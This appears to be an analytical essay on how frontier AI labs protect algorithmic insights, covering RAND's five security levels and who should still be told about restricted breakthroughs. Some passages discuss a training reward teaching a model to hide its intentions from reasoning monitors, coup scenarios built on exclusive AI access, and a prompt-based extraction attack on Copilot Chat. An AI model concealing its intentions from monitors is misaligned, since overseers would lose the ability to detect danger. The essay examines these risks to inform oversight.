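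These cases cannot show how often insights leak, because a company will probably never hear about an insight shared at a party. The Manhattan Project's count of leaks has the same limitation.

### How much there is to protect

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets should be protected as governments protect weapon designs. He expected the methods American labs were developing to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. By contrast, he thought export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs only about threefold, so he saw little sense in keeping chips from China while leaking the algorithms. He predicted that without better security the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

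He proposed that research staff hold security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material, and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. He thought this would be workable because only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access to the most important secrets. Conjecture calculated that if each person were 99 per cent reliable, cutting the number who know a secret from 1,000 to 50 would raise the chance of keeping it from almost nothing to about 60 per cent.

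He pointed to quantitative trading firms as evidence that private companies can manage this. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. AI labs in California are in a weaker position, however, because they cannot force departing staff to wait before joining a competitor. Trading firms commonly use non-compete clauses and pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, by which time some of what they know is out of date.

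Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that America would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed than to have everything stolen. He was comparing a modest slowdown with the worst possible leak, but his argument can also hold if less would leak. A 10 per cent slowdown loses five weeks of progress a year, so secrecy would still widen America's lead if it delayed rivals by more than that each year. He recognised that a single lab has less reason to accept the slowdown, since it would fall behind American competitors that did not.

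Buck and Anders are much less impressed by what the labs know. Buck guesses that joining a frontier lab would help him about as much as staying outside and getting all his information 2.5 months earlier. He thinks algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important kind of inside knowledge. Open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data, and their developers reveal a good deal about their training methods.

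They name some exceptions. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also learned early that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning would not be enough for huge gains in capability. It kept its work on reasoning models secret for about ten months, from at least November 2023 until it released o1. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. If so, a lab can also underestimate how long its secret will last.

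The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Buck was estimating how useful inside information would be to someone trying to make AI safe. Knowing the best settings for a training run would give such a person almost no help in predicting whether a model will deceive its users, but it could save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars. He also counts rumours as outside information, and he says researchers occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important secrets. His estimate may therefore be short partly because the labs keep secrets badly, as Aschenbrenner complained.

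Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in the middle of 2026. The breakthrough he had in mind was probably something like reasoning models, since he named reinforcement learning as part of the next stage of AI. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's o1 and published the method. There is no public evidence that it stole OpenAI's method, though a successful theft could still be secret, as Klaus Fuchs's was for years. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which requires only access to the product. So China got the breakthrough within Aschenbrenner's deadline, but apparently by a route that clearances and guarded rooms would not have blocked.

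He also expected American labs to be years ahead if they protected their algorithms. One estimate from this December puts Chinese models only 90 days behind. The estimate may overstate how much Chinese developers know, because distillation lets a developer match a model's abilities without matching the methods that produced them, as Buck and Anders point out.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap in methods can be large. At the usual pace of progress, developers of open-weight models would need about two years to match Magic's unpublished training recipe, which is evidence against the idea that there is little to protect. But if a company as small as Magic could find such a gain, larger competitors could probably find a similar one without stealing it.

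The speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining is a more direct test of the 2.5-month estimate. It began around February 2026 but stayed private until November, so outsiders may have waited as long as nine months for a fact that mattered a great deal for forecasting AI. However, they could try new models in the meantime, and employees would have needed several results to recognise the trend.

Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to grow if one company's AI systems start to speed up its own research, because a company that is safely ahead has less reason to release its models. Anthropic may already be more guarded for a similar reason, judging by its redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment.

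## RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights

The most detailed public plan for protecting algorithmic insights comes from outside the labs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it at RAND on 20 July 2026. It defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. The levels rely mainly on compartmentalization, which ranges from informal discretion at level 2 to separate buildings at level 5.

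### What RAND set out to answer

A lab using the framework picks an insight and the kind of attacker it wants to keep out, then looks up the protection it would probably need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection or estimate how much harm the theft of any particular insight would do. They also do not rank the measures within a level, so a lab that can afford only some of them has to decide for itself which matter most.

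The framework extends one that RAND published in 2024 for model weights, which also has five levels. Each insight level includes the measures from the same-numbered weight level and adds others. A lab can still aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed remotely. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged which classes of attacker could use each route to an insight, and how well defences could block it. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and searched published sources for real cases. It then revised the draft after comments from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry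 group founded by leading AI companies.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND describes each class by the people, time and money an attacker could devote to one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Who may see a protected insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Any employee who can log in |
| 2 | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams that need it, as their managers judge |
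| 3 | Criminal gang, industrial spy or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | People on a compartment's access list |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state help | People on the list, with joint approval for the most sensitive insights |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Staff who work in that compartment and no other |

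RAND's security levels offer less assurance as the attackers they address get stronger. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, while a level 5 lab could plausibly claim only to stop most of those that level 5 addresses.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request through an invented company. The company's Training Process team has a secret recipe for training models with much less compute than rivals need. Dr Chen, on the Data Curation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that she can decide which data to prioritise next.

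### Levels 1 and 2: ordinary security and discretion

If the company has no protection, a colleague can paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen can download it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any of those employees' accounts gets the recipe, and the company cannot find out how many copies exist.

Level 1 is ordinary computer security, such as two-step logins and software that monitors laptops for intrusions. The company now encrypts and logs Chen's messages, but she and every other employee can still open the full recipe, so one stolen login exposes every insight the company has.

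At level 2, only the Training Process team and people with an explicit need can open the recipe. Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of that team. The leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, because Chen does not need the recipe itself. An attacker who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's work. This depends on managers' judgement, and a busy team leader could still send her everything.

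Level 2 also includes encrypted disks, security training, formal exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers. RAND considers the burden of both levels minimal. That seems too optimistic for a research lab, because level 2 already requires employees to justify sharing an insight widely. Chen only has to wait for two managers to reply, but a colleague who has never heard of the recipe will not know to ask about it.

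### Level 3: named compartments

At level 3 the company formally defines its compartments and gives them codewords that reveal nothing about their contents. The Training Process compartment becomes ALPINE and Data Curation becomes SUMMIT. Each has a list of the people allowed in, which the company's computers enforce automatically. Members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to their compartment. The lists start at level 2 in RAND's summary table but at level 3 in its detailed descriptions.

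Chen can no longer get anything directly from ALPINE. The compartment's owner has to authorise an answer, and an ALPINE researcher writes a "sanitized summary", which describes how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary travels through a logged channel, labelled with its source. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert.

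The alert is a false alarm in this case, and somebody has to spend time checking it. But the same system should flag an employee who keeps requesting material from many compartments, which is how an insider might try to piece together the company's methods. The system also limits how much an outsider could learn by collecting summaries.

This is the first level at which RAND expects employees to notice real constraints. They can work on insights only on company devices, can't use USB drives, and face limits on screenshots, printing and copying text into unapproved programs. They clear their desks of sensitive papers when they leave. The company screens recruits for sensitive roles, does spot checks and uses software to look for unusual behaviour. Defence contractors already work in much the same way, so RAND thinks an ordinary company could manage it.

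### Level 4: separate keys and joint approval

Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. RAND also recommends that independent assessors test each compartment for ways around its barriers.

Two authorised ALPINE employees must now approve Chen's request. The company marks her copy of the summary so that it can trace a leak to her, and re-encrypts the copy with SUMMIT's keys. The operating system then tags any document she creates from the summary and applies the same export restrictions to it. If she uses one figure from the summary in a ten-page plan for buying data, the whole plan could become hard to share.

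Another level 4 measure is for the lab to give different groups slightly different false versions of an insight, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and watch for those versions to appear elsewhere. This might identify who repeated an insight aloud, which a mark on a document cannot do, because the altered setting could survive a conversation. However, researchers might waste an experiment on a false version, so the lab would have to make sure that nobody relied on one for real work.

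At this level, employees leave their phones outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and the company may search them on the way out. They can work remotely only from a few approved locations. The company also reviews their papers and social media profiles, restricts their foreign travel and requires those with the most sensitive access to report relationships that might expose them to pressure.

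People in powerful roles must also take holidays while someone else does their job, since the replacement may notice misuse that the usual holder of the role had been hiding. This limits how small a compartment can be. If two people must approve every request and one may be on holiday, at least three need that authority.

### Level 5: separate buildings and staff

At level 5, ALPINE and SUMMIT have separate, shielded buildings. They share no network and use different suppliers. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and people who move between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period.

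Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to administrators who are cleared to handle requests but not technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, with two people present, and wipe the device afterwards. At least five people, including Chen, have handled a question that one colleague could have answered in a chat message.

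Employees may not discuss protected insights outside the secure areas, even in private conversation. They cannot work on the insights from home, and the company may forbid some trips or require employees to live on or near the site. RAND also limits access to people cleared by a single country, so foreign staff would normally lose access. At Los Alamos, such a rule would have excluded the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviets but were American.

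The buildings can take years to plan, construct and accredit, and might need government help. A lab that started building after a discovery could not expect to finish before most insights had lost their value. A lab would therefore have to decide on level 5 for a whole research programme before knowing what the programme would find.

### What Chen can do with the summary

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain in detail what an attacker gains from Chen's summary at each level, but say little about what Chen loses by not having the recipe.

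Suppose Chen reads in the summary that the recipe makes training ten times as efficient when half the data is computer code, but only six times as efficient when a tenth is code (these figures are invented). She can reasonably prioritize collecting more code. She cannot train a model with the recipe or check whether the figures are right. Nor can she predict what would happen if three-quarters of the data were code; for that she has to send another request and wait again.

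She also does not know why code helps. The recipe might work especially well on long documents, and code files are often long. If so, long books might be just as useful and easier to obtain. A researcher who could read the recipe might see this quickly, but Chen would probably not think to ask. The ALPINE researcher who writes the summary might see it but may not know that Chen's team could get the books. The unsafe uranium storage at Oak Ridge came from a similar gap in knowledge.

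The summary can also reveal more than RAND's example suggests. A rival who stole it would learn that a tenfold gain was possible and might keep looking for one. A summary that ranked the data mixtures without giving the size of the gain would often be enough for Chen and would reveal much less. Its writer therefore needs to know what decision Chen is trying to make.

### People as the main route of loss

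RAND lists 44 ways an insight could leak. It took 38 from its earlier work on model weights and added six. Five of the new ones concern what people know, say or display: former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building or inside it, and glances at a screen. The sixth is tampered training data that causes a model to reveal insights later.

The workshop participants consistently considered people the most serious threat. Employees can be bribed or blackmailed into revealing an insight, but they can also reveal one accidentally, at a conference or over dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details are secret. Former employees may not recognise that a method they now take for granted belongs to their old company.

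The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees falling for a deception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers looked around offices for sensitive information and saw some in 91 per cent of attempts. The result suggests that many offices leave a good deal of sensitive information in view, although the companies were not AI labs and the testers were looking for any sensitive information, not a training method.

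Known cases give some support to the experts' view, although they leave out most careless conversations. Fuchs, Linwei Ding at Google and the engineers who helped photograph TSMC's files were all insiders, but a hacker read OpenAI's internal forum from outside.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

Many labs give their programmers an AI assistant that suggests code. To be useful, the assistant may need to search the company's code or have trained on it, which can give it wider access than any single employee has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it might include restricted methods in its suggestions to people who aren't allowed to open the original files. They report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this.

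At Chen's company, an assistant that had read ALPINE's code could include a few of the recipe's settings in its answer to a routine question from Chen about her own program. She might not realise where they came from. The log of transfers between compartments would not record this unless it also covered the assistant's answers.

RAND cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used programming assistant, that let an attacker extract code from other people's private repositories. Researchers demonstrated the flaw in 2025 through a deliberate attack, so the demonstration shows that an assistant's broad access is dangerous but not how often assistants reveal secrets by accident.

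Some of RAND's measures partly address the problem. Level 2 restricts the use of highly sensitive insights as training data, especially for models that outsiders can use. Level 4 forbids assistants that send code to an outside company. But a frontier lab usually has its own assistant, so that ban would not stop leaks between the lab's compartments.

The right control depends on how the assistant gets its information. If it searches files, the lab can limit each search to files the user may open. Level 3's automatic access lists should make this possible. But if the lab has trained the model on ALPINE's code, it cannot reliably limit what the model learned to users who may see that code. The lab would have to keep ALPINE's code out of the general assistant's training and give the compartment a separate model if the compartment needed one.

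None of the listed measures addresses an assistant that works out the recipe without seeing it. The same worry applies to the secret cryptographic findings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How strong the evidence is

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND did not compare leak rates at companies with different protections, and probably could not have, since nobody has reliable figures. The real cases it cites show that a route exists, but not how often anyone uses it or how much a given security level would reduce leaks.

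The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score for a route therefore seems to mean that many experts thought it feasible, not that it is common. Readers cannot check how closely the experts agreed on each route, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores contains the story of Dr Chen instead.

The panel was also much better qualified to judge security than research. RAND lists one of the 20 experts under AI research, one under AI safety, and most of the others under some branch of security. The experts could judge whether separate encryption keys would stop an intruder, but most had less basis for judging how much a training team would lose if its members could not read each other's code. RAND does not estimate that loss, in time or money, for any of the five security levels.

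The Dr Chen example is also easier to defend against than some real cases would be, because the attacker nearly always starts on her side of the barrier, outside ALPINE, and wants something inside it. An ALPINE researcher who decided to betray the company would already know the recipe, as Fuchs knew the implosion design. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, including senior researchers, but its compartments mainly limit which other secrets that researcher could take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that even at level 5 a recruited insider could give away their own compartment's insight, and that planted employees are hard to detect.

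The case for using some form of compartments is stronger than the case for any particular security level. The experts agreed that compartments are essential and largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. The reasoning is also simple, since people can't pass on an insight they have never seen.

### The disagreement over levels 4 and 5

The experts disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered it essential against attacks by states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that never become public, but they have spent their careers in organisations where such precautions are normal. Even if RAND published its scores, they would not show which group is right.

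Measures that slow research caused a different kind of disagreement. Supporters of strict security generally accepted that it would have serious drawbacks, and critics generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed over whether the protection justified the drawbacks. More information about attackers would only partly settle this, because the answer also depends on how valuable the insight is, how long it would stay valuable and how much worse off the world would be if it spread, which RAND leaves the labs to judge.

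For most insights, level 3 seems a more sensible target than level 5. Its compartments and monitoring make it much harder for one employee to collect everything, and a lab can adopt them without moving its researchers into secure buildings. But level 3 would not be enough to protect an insight that a capable state was determined to steal. A lab that expected to make such discoveries would need to start preparing years in advance for level 4 or level 5, or accept that it could only delay the theft.

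### Where the labs stand

No frontier lab appears to have responded publicly to the framework since July, and nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of it. The nearest thing to a test came in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for model weights. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. All three accounts rely on the Financial Times story.

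The reviews did not grade the protection of insights. But each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number, so a company that falls short of level 3 for weights also falls short of level 3 for insights, however good its compartments are. If the reviews are right, neither company meets level 4. OpenAI's "tents" and Anthropic's need-to-know rule for efficiency techniques resemble parts of levels 2 and 3, so both may be further ahead in limiting who knows an insight than in protecting the computers that hold it.

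Improving those computers would also be expensive. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could cost the companies heavily, the same objection that divided RAND's experts.

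## Who must still be told when an insight is restricted

RAND's framework gives a lab more help in deciding who may not see an insight than in deciding who must still be told about it. A compartment can hide a jump in capability from the people who are supposed to check it. Safety staff may then miss a hazard because they don't know what has changed, or a few executives may gain a capability that nobody else can contest.

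### Hazards that safety staff miss

Suppose a lab re-tests its models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last tests. A secret method that makes training ten times as efficient raises effective compute tenfold on the same chips. A safety team that has not heard of the method would be unaware of the danger, like the workers who stored uranium at Oak Ridge. It would count the chips, find no increase and schedule no tests.

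Labs may never evaluate some models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the example of variants that a company builds only for its own safety research. It recommends an automated check of every internal model to decide which ones need full tests. The check would cover what the model can do, which company systems it can reach and what a thief could do with it. This can be done without knowing a secret training method, but somebody has to enter the model in the inventory first, and a secretive team may be reluctant to do that.

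People outside the company have even less information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that progress through software alone needs no new data centres, which have so far helped outsiders notice what labs are doing. The report imagines a lab whose AI systems raise algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year. The lab would make a year's ordinary progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. A single tenfold insight would be more abrupt, providing about two years of ordinary progress at once.

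In a milder case, outsiders learned of the speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining only months after it began. This delay is not evidence that OpenAI's own safety staff were uninformed.

### Capabilities that nobody else can contest

Stix and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. They find this conceivable partly because a company that fears leaks could limit access this way as an ordinary security decision. The group might plan from the start to seize power, or begin with harmless projects and drift into it. Corporate abuse normally requires the help of employees, who might object or leave a paper trail, but AI systems could do much of that work instead.

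*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, treats this kind of exclusive access as one of three main risk factors, along with AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader and systems with secret loyalties. Stix and colleagues draw on Forethought's work for ways a coup might happen, such as hacking into automated military systems or secretly developing advanced weapons.

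These scenarios are hypothetical, and a training method alone gives nobody power, because the group would still need chips to train and run a model. But an efficiency gain makes the training easier to hide. If a frontier training run takes up most of a lab's chips for months, many employees will know about it. With a tenfold gain, training an equally capable model would take a tenth of the computing, and the run might pass for one of the lab's larger experiments.

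Adding engineers to the compartment would not help much if they all answer to the same executive. Someone the executive cannot easily dismiss also has to know about the capability.

### Telling overseers the effects but not the method

The usual reply to both worries is that overseers can learn that a gain exists, how large it is and what it makes possible, without learning how it works. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend combining need-to-know rules for access to powerful internal systems with what they call targeted transparency. Staff who use a system, and in some cases a government agency, would receive a description of its abilities and the rules on who may use it. The agency would also get safety test results. The public would get only an outline of the company's procedures, because more detail might encourage rivals to race.

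A lab could write a similar report on an efficiency gain. The report would include the size of the gain, how it changes with scale, which models have already been trained with the method, and which abilities improved. The lab would also estimate how much computing power an outsider would need to use the method, and assess whether it works on models anyone can download.

Overseers can check part of such a report themselves. An auditor who can test a finished model and inspect the records of chip use can estimate how much capability the lab got from its computing power, without reading any code. An executive who wanted to understate the gain would have to falsify those records or hide the model. This check works only once a model exists, and it won't reveal what the method would do in a much larger run.

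Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the size of a gain is also sensitive. The report on effects therefore needs a restricted list of readers too, though a longer one than the list for the method.

### Safety judgments that need the method

People deciding whether to repeat tests, strengthen security or postpone a training run usually need to know only the insight's effects, but other decisions depend on how the method works.

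A restricted insight might make a model harder to monitor. Labs look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A more efficient method might let the model do more of that reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Someone who reported a tenfold gain and better mathematics scores would leave this out unless they realised it mattered.

If a training method rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions, and later tests will make the model look safer than it is. A safety researcher would need to see the reward to suspect this. Test results are also misleading if the training data contained the test questions, and a researcher would need to look at how the lab prepared the data to find that out.

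Safety staff could ask the people inside the compartment about known problems, such as whether the method changes how much reasoning the model writes out, but they can't ask about problems they haven't thought of. It would be safer to put one or two safety researchers inside the compartment, where they could read everything, and give them authority to warn people outside it.

Telling two more researchers only slightly raises the risk of a leak. If each person is 99 per cent reliable, as Conjecture assumes for illustration, adding two people to a compartment of 20 lowers the chance that everyone keeps the secret from 82 to 80 per cent. A more serious drawback is that the two researchers may lack the right expertise, or may come to share the project team's enthusiasm. They should at least report to someone outside the project.

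### What each overseer needs to know

| Who | What to tell them | Whether they need the method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Size of the gain, models and abilities affected, changes that could weaken tests or monitoring | One or two members do |
| Security team | Who knows the insight, where the lab stores it, who might want to steal it | Rarely |
| Board | Size of the gain, what it enables, who can use it, any objections from safety staff | No |
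| Outside auditor | Access to finished models, records of chip use, access lists | Sometimes |
| Government | Abilities that affect national security, and how the lab protects them | Usually not |

To notice someone removing the insight, the security team has to be able to recognise it. A member of the compartment can give the team file names and distinctive terms for the monitoring software to look for, which reveals much less than explaining the method would.

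A board can overrule executives only on matters it knows about, so it should hear from the safety researchers inside the compartment as well as from the chief executive. Stix and colleagues propose a separate oversight board that would make the final decision on whether the company may use a new system internally. Outside experts could sit on it at first, and government officials later. They concede that a company may be able to disband or overrule such a board, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board.

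Outside auditors would need some access to the method to judge whether tests were still valid. Stix and colleagues suggest that outside experts who evaluate models sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, work on the company's premises so that they cannot take information away. The same arrangement would suit an auditor who had to read a secret training recipe.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that the US government should require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. It also proposes extending the government's voluntary tests, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to earlier stages of development. In return, the government could warn companies about foreign spies' tactics.

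Telling the government has its own risks. Officials could misuse an exclusive capability as easily as executives could, so it is safer to inform both an agency and the board than to inform either alone. A government may also respond by narrowing access further, as the NSA did when it asked labs to confine cryptographic research to a small team.

### Whether the rules cover an efficiency gain

No rule now in force appears to require a report because of an efficiency gain alone. The rules cover models, incidents and companies' general procedures, so a gain matters only once it affects one of these.

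California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) comes closest to requiring disclosure, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. The state would therefore learn of a secret method only indirectly, through the assessment of a model trained with it.

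The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. A hostile state catching up does not qualify. The published framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights but need not cover the security of insights, and the theft of a training method is not a reportable incident.

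An efficiency gain can take a model out of the law's scope. A model that once required 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need 5 × 10²⁵ after a tenfold gain, which is half the threshold. Frontier labs would probably use the saved compute to train a larger model, so this matters more for small developers. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

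Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the employee who wrote a risk report did not know about the secret method, the company might claim this exception. It is unclear whether a court would accept that claim if other people in the company knew about the method.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would still cover the same model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market. A method that a lab uses only internally does not trigger this report. On Stix and colleagues' reading,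 the Act could still reach internal systems, because it also covers systems that a company supplies "for own use".

In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs note that the Act's definition centres on capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models, and that the compute threshold may soon work less well. According to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission could use these powers to ask about a gain, but it would first need some reason to suspect one.

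OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. The accord is nonbinding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. Whether the new auditors are told about a secret training method will probably depend on their contracts.

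Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compared in December 2026. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would not cover a method in internal use. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A large efficiency gain could exceed such a limit, though most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

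### Whistleblowers and confidentiality agreements

A researcher who joins a compartment typically signs an agreement not to discuss it. Under California's law, however, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The last option lets a compartment member alert safety staff who are not on the access list.

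Covered employees under SB 53 are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. It could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. If it covers only part of the safety team, engineers who know about a secret method may not be protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, and the protected safety staff may not know about the method.

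The law protects all employees who report a legal violation, such as a misleading risk statement, to the authorities. It generally does not protect contractors, even though labs often use them to test models. It also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, and an employee who did so could still face a claim for breach of contract or theft of a trade secret.

Federal trade secret law separately protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A large efficiency gain is legal, so a researcher who only thought it was dangerous could not rely on this protection. The researcher would be safer describing what the method makes possible without explaining how it works, which the attorney general would rarely need to know.

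Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month they must update the person who made a report, and at least once a quarter they must share the reports with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A warning can therefore reach the board even if the executives in charge of the compartment don't want it to.

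However, anonymity is hard to preserve in a small group. If only ten people know about an insight, a report about it probably came from one of them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation.

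Government secrecy could weaken these protections further. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a lab that restricted an insight under such a contract might be able to enforce silence that it could not impose without the contract. A lab that wants warnings to reach its overseers could name in every compartment agreement the safety staff, directors and officials whom members may always speak to, and give contractors the same right.

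## Handling an employee's sudden efficiency breakthrough

Suppose Ruth, a researcher at a frontier lab, changes a few lines of training code and finds that a small model reaches its usual score with a ninth of the usual compute. She tells four colleagues before anyone has considered whether to keep it secret. No frontier lab appears to have published a procedure for this, although biosecurity researchers have published one for handling hazardous results.

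### What the change is worth

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rival that never learns of Ruth's change will need two years to match its ninefold gain. In general, the lead in years is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the annual improvement factor, here ln 9 / ln 3 = 2. Ruth's lab would keep improving during those two years, so it could stay two years ahead for as long as the change remained exclusive and still worked with newer methods.

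The lead is shorter if progress is faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites progress of two- to sixfold a year, so a ninefold gain is worth 3.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.2 years at the fastest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests, then estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling. Its central estimate is sixfold a year for the most capable models and ninefold for the most efficient ones. At the ninefold rate, Ruth's gain equals one year's progress. But the range around the ninefold estimate runs from 3 to 40, largely because the estimate depends on how much extra compute helps a model, which could be measured in only three model families.

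Progress may also have accelerated since then. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. If algorithmic efficiency alone had doubled its pace, a threefold annual gain would have become ninefold, and Ruth's lead would again be one year. If it had accelerated sevenfold, as Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's pretraining, a two-year lead would shrink to about three and a half months. That is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI's record also reflects bigger training runs. One to two years is a reasonable working range for her lead.

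All this assumes that the gain is real, and a ninefold gain from a few lines would be extraordinary. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, six years of public improvements to model recipes added up to only a 3.7-fold gain. But a ninefold gain is still possible. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain that did not come from the transformer came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which a lab can achieve by changing two numbers.

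### How long the change stays exclusive

The lab loses exclusive use of the change when somebody leaks it or another group finds it. If each of the *n* people who know about it has about a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of *r* per year, then leaks and rediscoveries together happen at a rate of *np* + *r* per year. If these rates stay constant, the average wait for the first leak or rediscovery is 1/(*np* + *r*) years.

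The table assumes that *p* is 0.005, or one chance in 200 per person per year.

| People informed | Years exclusive if *r* = 0.25 | Years exclusive if *r* = 1 | Years exclusive if *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
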